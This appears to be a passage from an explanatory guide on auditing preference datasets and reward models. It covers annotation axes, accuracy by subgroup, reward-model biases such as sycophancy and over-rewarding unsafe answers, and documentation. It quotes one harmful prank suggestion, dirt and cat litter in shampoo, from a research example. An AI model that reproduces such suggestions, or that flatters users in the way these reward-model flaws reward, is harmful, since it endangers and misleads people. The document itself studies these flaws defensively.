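The method converts each response into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers, and subtracts response B's embedding from response A's. The result captures how the two responses differ, but people can't interpret it directly. The researchers therefore train a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that learns to reconstruct these differences from only 32 features. On average, about four features are non-zero for any pair. With so few features, the network reconstructs the differences best if each feature represents one that recurs in many pairs. If a feature tracks emojis, for example, a positive value means that A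 has more of them, a negative value means that B does, and zero means that emojis don't distinguish the two.

Next, a language model reads five pairs with large values on a feature and describes what separates the responses. Another model gets only the description and marks which response in each of 300 other pairs fits it better. If these marks don't correlate with the feature's values, the researchers discard the description. Across seven datasets, an average of about 20 of the 32 features passed this test.

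The developer can now compare the descriptions with the axes the candidates were supposed to vary on. An axis that doesn't appear in the descriptions may still be present in a small share of pairs. In Community Alignment, increasing the number of features from 32 to 128 increased the number of distinct features that passed from 24 to 72. The developer should count pairs by hand before deciding that an axis is missing.

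Annotators for PRISM and Community Alignment had the same instruction to start conversations about values, but the responses they saw varied along different axes. In PRISM, the responses differed mostly in style, tone and refusal. When asked about abortion, for example, one model would give information and another would decline to discuss it. In Community Alignment, the style was fairly uniform, and the responses differed in content and values, such as whether they were optimistic or critical, or recommended luxury or budget options. Movva and colleagues think the likely cause is sampling, since only Community Alignment used sampling that called for diverse values. A developer who wants to know both when an assistant should engage and which values it should express would need candidate responses that differ in both respects.

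### What the labels add

The third step uses the annotators' choices. For each feature, the researchers fit this equation:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(α + β × feature + γ × difference in length)

A positive β means that people tend to choose the response with more of the feature. The length term separates a preference for long responses from other preferences. α is a constant. The researchers then convert β into a change in win rate.

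On LMArena, the largest effect was the 31-point penalty for refusing, a feature that appeared in 16 percent of pairs. Movva and colleagues flipped the labels on up to 1,000 of the pairs where this feature was strongest, so that the refusal won, and trained a reward model on the result. Its accuracy on the safety questions in RewardBench 2 rose from 8.9 to 46.2 percent, still below half, with no clear loss on other tasks. Guessing would score 25 percent, so training on the original votes had made the reward model favour unsafe responses.

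Flipping labels overrules the annotators who chose them. This is reasonable if the annotators are judging on the designers' behalf, but not if the developer has promised to be bound by the annotators' choices.

If the dataset records who made each choice, the same regression can test whether an axis describing people affected their preferences. In Community Alignment, Movva and colleagues found 17 cases in which a feature's effect differed significantly between groups. Country and political orientation accounted for five each, education for four, gender for two and age for one. The clearest difference was between political groups, over cultural or spiritual reflections. This check therefore identifies preferences that may be skewed because the dataset's American sample leans left.

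The method has several blind spots:

- **Correctness.** The researchers removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding, because embeddings are unlikely to capture whether an answer is right. Two responses that recommend 5 ml and 50 ml of the same medicine would probably look almost identical.
- **The prompt.** The embeddings cover only the responses, so agreeing with a false claim can look the same as agreeing with a true one. Adding information about the prompt improved predictions very little on average, though it helped more on Anthropic's early data.
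- **Languages other than English.** The researchers left these conversations out so that they and their expert reviewers could check the results.
- **Causes.** A feature may predict people's choices only because it accompanies something else they care about.

The list also explains some datasets much better than others. The features achieved 93 percent of a full reward model's improvement over guessing on LMArena, but only 30 percent on Anthropic's early data, so most of what a reward model can learn from the Anthropic data is missing from the list.

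### Accuracy by cell

Once the reward model exists, the developer can test it on comparisons held back from training. The usual result is a single figure, the share of pairs in which the model scores the preferred response higher. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) warns that an aggregate score can mask disagreements between populations, and simple arithmetic shows how well it can hide them. If a reward model is right 78 percent of the time for 95 percent of the comparisons, but no better than guessing for the other 5 percent, its overall accuracy is

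0.95 × 78 + 0.05 × 50 = 76.6 percent

Few developers would investigate a drop of 1.4 points. Even if the model were right only 20 percent of the time in the small stratum, overall accuracy would still be 75.1 percent, though the model would have learned roughly the opposite of what those people want.

The developer therefore has to report accuracy separately for each stratum or cell, and needs enough test comparisons in each. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference between two groups at the usual 5 percent significance level, the number needed from each group is approximately

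n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies. Telling 75 percent from 70 percent takes about 1,250 comparisons per group, and telling 75 from 60 takes about 150. Both figures assume that every comparison comes from a different person.

Comparing one cell with everything else takes fewer comparisons, because the developer already knows the accuracy of the rest fairly precisely. About 660 are enough to detect a five-point gap. But testing 40 combinations of topic and behaviour would take 26,400 comparisons, more than twice the 12,000 that the developer could afford for training. About two of the 40 cells would also look significantly different by chance. A more realistic plan is to choose in advance a few cells where a failure would do the most harm or where recruitment fell short, and to look only for large gaps in the others.

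Low accuracy in a cell may reflect disagreement among the people in it rather than a failure of the reward model. If 60 percent of them prefer response A and 40 percent prefer B for every prompt, no model can be right more than 60 percent of the time. The developer can estimate this limit from pairs that several people judged. Two people agree 52 percent of the time when opinion splits 60 to 40 (0.6² + 0.4²), and 82 percent of the time when it splits 90 to 10. A model with 58 percent accuracy is close to the 60 percent limit in the first case but far below the 90 percent limit in the second.

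The labels may also be wrong. In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) found that a reward model trained on Anthropic's early data scored the rejected response higher in 26 percent of pairs. They also had GPT-4 Turbo judge which response was more helpful or harmless. It agreed with the annotators on 86 percent of the pairs where the reward model matched them both before and after training on this data, but on only 34 percent of the pairs where the reward model contradicted them both times. Some of those labels may be mistakes, or the two models may apply a similar standard of helpfulness that differs from the annotators'. A developer who finds a weak cell should have new people relabel a sample of it before paying for more data.

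Revel and colleagues also measured how the reward for each behaviour changed during training. They used GPT-4 Turbo to mark every response for 19 features, then used a regression to estimate how much each feature added to the reward. Harmlessness lowered the reward by 0.85 points in an earlier version of the model and raised it by 2.09 after training on Anthropic's data. The reward for eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. If the developer's own results show that the reward for some behaviour hardly changed, the comparisons may never have tested that behaviour.

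Any list of tests should include some known problems with reward models. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) examined five high-quality reward models and found that problems with length, sycophancy and overconfidence persisted. They also found biases toward the styles of particular language models and biases related to the order of answers.

### Letting the reward model find its own failures

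Accuracy by cell can reveal a problem only in cells that somebody has defined. To find other problems, a developer can search for responses that the reward model scores wrongly and then look for what they have in common.

*Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* describes a search that uses a reward model's own scores to find responses it scores wrongly. To find good responses with low scores, the search uses a language model trained to write the kind of response people preferred. At each step, it takes the language model's five most likely next words or word fragments and picks the one that gives the text so far a low reward, while trying to keep the text fluent. To find bad responses with high scores, it uses a language model trained on flipped labels and picks for high rewards instead.

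The researchers compared this guided search with random edits and with prompting a language model to change attributes from a list. Both alternatives found bad responses that the reward model overrated, but no good responses that it underrated. The guided search found both types, although it too missed some of the overrated ones.

Someone still has to interpret the results because, as the researchers acknowledge, their method finds failures but not the reasons for them. In one example, a user asks what to put in a person's shampoo as a prank. The search produced a refusal that scored −3.6, well below the 0.7 for a response that suggested dirt, cat litter and crushed vitamins that might cause an allergic reaction. The reward model seems to undervalue refusals, but this refusal is also rambling and full of garbled words, which could explain its low score.

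Adding corrected failures to the training data made the reward model more robust on average to changes such as padding and misspelling, but slightly less robust to capital letters. The researchers generated these failures from only 5 percent of the training pairs. Accuracy on ordinary pairs from one dataset fell from 68.75 to 67.01 percent, but the test used 512 pairs, so the drop could be due to chance.

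### Rewording the responses

Rewriting two responses without changing their meaning should not change which one a reward model scores higher. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) tests this by finding the five words or word fragments in each response that the reward is most sensitive to, and having GPT-4o replace them with others that have the same meaning. This is repeated until the other response scores higher, up to 15 times.

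On Anthropic's harmlessness data, rewordings chosen to cause errors reversed 41.0 percent of the preferences that a Skywork reward model built on Llama had got right. The figure was 37.8 percent for a Skywork model built on Qwen and 53.2 percent for Beaver, which had been through safety training. Ordinary differences in wording would therefore reverse far fewer.

In one of the reversed pairs, the user says they feel better when drunk. The preferred response originally suggested deep breathing or mindfulness instead of alcohol. The rewritten version kept roughly the same meaning but was much chattier, beginning "Wow, it seems like alcohol is your go-to", and it lost to a response that expressed pleasure that the user enjoyed drinking. Formality may therefore be an axis that the dataset failed to cover. A developer could test this by changing only the formality of a few hundred responses. One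 pair isn't enough evidence, particularly since the researchers found that reversals caused by rewording usually couldn't be traced to a single word.

### Asking for reasons

Annotators can also explain their choices. Movva and colleagues used a language model to check whether 5,000 written explanations from Community Alignment matched features that their method had found without using the explanations. They found that 60.4 percent of the explanations matched at least one of the response pair's four active features, compared with 33.3 percent for four inactive features chosen at random. This is good evidence that the features reflect what people notice.

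The remaining 40 percent are the ones to read for missing axes. One annotator praised a plot outline for being the most structured, but the strongest feature for that pair concerned time management. Explanations can also be mistaken. Another annotator liked a response for making clear that the design program Sketch was for iOS, but the response said macOS. This suggests that this annotator's choices are weak evidence about factual accuracy.

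If a dataset has no written reasons, a language model can supply some. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) had a language model write reasons for choosing each option in a pair, then condense them into a short list of named dimensions. For chatbot responses, the 15 dimensions included conciseness, structure and emotional resonance. They captured only 6 percent of the variation between responses, while the best possible 15 would have captured about 43 percent. Much of that variation may not matter to anyone, but the gap is a reason not to treat such a list as complete.

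People's agreement with a suggested reason does not prove that it is correct. In two experiments, Wojtowicz and colleagues showed participants the preferences a model had inferred from each choice and let them keep or remove each preference. Their corrections improved predictions of their other choices by 4.5 percentage points on moral dilemmas, but made no significant difference on films (−0.7 points). The participants choosing films still preferred the taste profiles that used their corrections.

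A stricter test is to change the response and see whether the reward changes. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had language models propose behaviours that might explain why one response scored higher than another, then added each behaviour to the lower-scoring response and removed it from the higher-scoring one. For one reward model, only 36 percent of GPT-4o's proposals changed the reward in the expected direction both times. A model trained on the results of such tests reached 48 percent.

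He and colleagues examined 50 pairs of responses and identified six behaviours that a Mistral-based reward model seemed to reward without good reason, including padding, polished wording, and repeating the user's details back to them. They then trained the model on pairs in which the worse response had one of these behaviours. Its score on a test of such weaknesses rose from 70.2 to 78.7 percent. However, training on the same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2 percent, so most of the improvement came from the extra data.

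A search that finds nothing is hard to interpret. *UNMASK* (2026) describes a tool that looks for superficial features, such as length or apologetic phrases, that predict which response is preferred. On RewardBench 2, it found known biases without being told to look for them, but for prompts with precise instructions, none of its 95 candidate features held up. The tool can't show whether the data has no such pattern or has one that the tool can't express.

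### What to write down

No search can prove that every important axis is present, so other people need to know which axes the developer considered. Current documentation rarely includes this information. *Social Bias in Popular Question-Answering Benchmarks* (2025) found that 17 of 29 papers on benchmarks with human annotators gave no demographic information about the annotators. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026), an audit of language-technology papers from 2018 to 2025, found that annotators' pay, training, demographics and levels of agreement are still substantially underreported. Google's first Gemini report mentions considering gender presentation, age, race and ethnicity for "certain data creation and evaluation initiatives", but Chalkidis points out that it is unclear whether these included the preference data.

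Some datasets document parts of the decision well. For HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues published the prompt axes. For Community Alignment, Zhang and colleagues report that the median annotator made 67 comparisons and that the instructions asked for individual opinions instead of judgments against a set of rules. Such instructions are worth publishing because, as *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) notes, many projects don't fully specify what makes a response good.

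A developer could record the whole decision on one page. This invented example is for a dataset of 12,000 comparisons:

| Entry | What the developer writes |
|---|---|
| Target | Adults living in Canada, counted equally whether or not they use the assistant |
| Balanced axes | People: age, sex and first language. Prompts: ten topics. Responses: refusal, deference, uncertainty and length |
| Axes recorded but not balanced | Education and political orientation, because quotas on both would have left too many cells unfilled |
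| Axes dropped | Province: the pilot found a 2-point gap in win rates, with a margin of error of 3 points. Medical expertise: too expensive, so two pharmacists check answers about medicines |
| Allocation | 100 comparisons for each of the 40 combinations of topic and behaviour, and the other 8,000 by the square root of each topic's share of traffic. No weights in training |
| Annotators | 600 people, with a median of 20 comparisons each, told to give their own opinion |
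| Empty or thin cells | Self-harm: no pairs that compare a refusal with an answer, because the model always refused. Tax questions: 14 comparisons by French speakers over 60 |
| Checks | Candidates differed on deference in 3 percent of pairs at first, and in 22 percent after the developer rewrote the generation instructions. Accuracy reported by topic and language |

The reasons matter as much as the list because they let readers disagree. The pilot's result for provinces is compatible with a true gap of 5 points, which someone in Quebec might consider too large to ignore. Anyone who reuses the dataset can learn from the entry on self-harm that the data contain no evidence about when people want an answer instead of a refusal, however many comparisons there are on health.

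The developer should compile the list of empty cells after collection, because a recruitment plan can't show who didn't take part or which responses the model refused to write. If only one French speaker over 60 answered the tax questions, publishing that person's choices alongside their age, language and politics could identify them. For very small cells like this, the developer can instead report that the cell has fewer than 20 comparisons and withhold the combination of characteristics from the public data.
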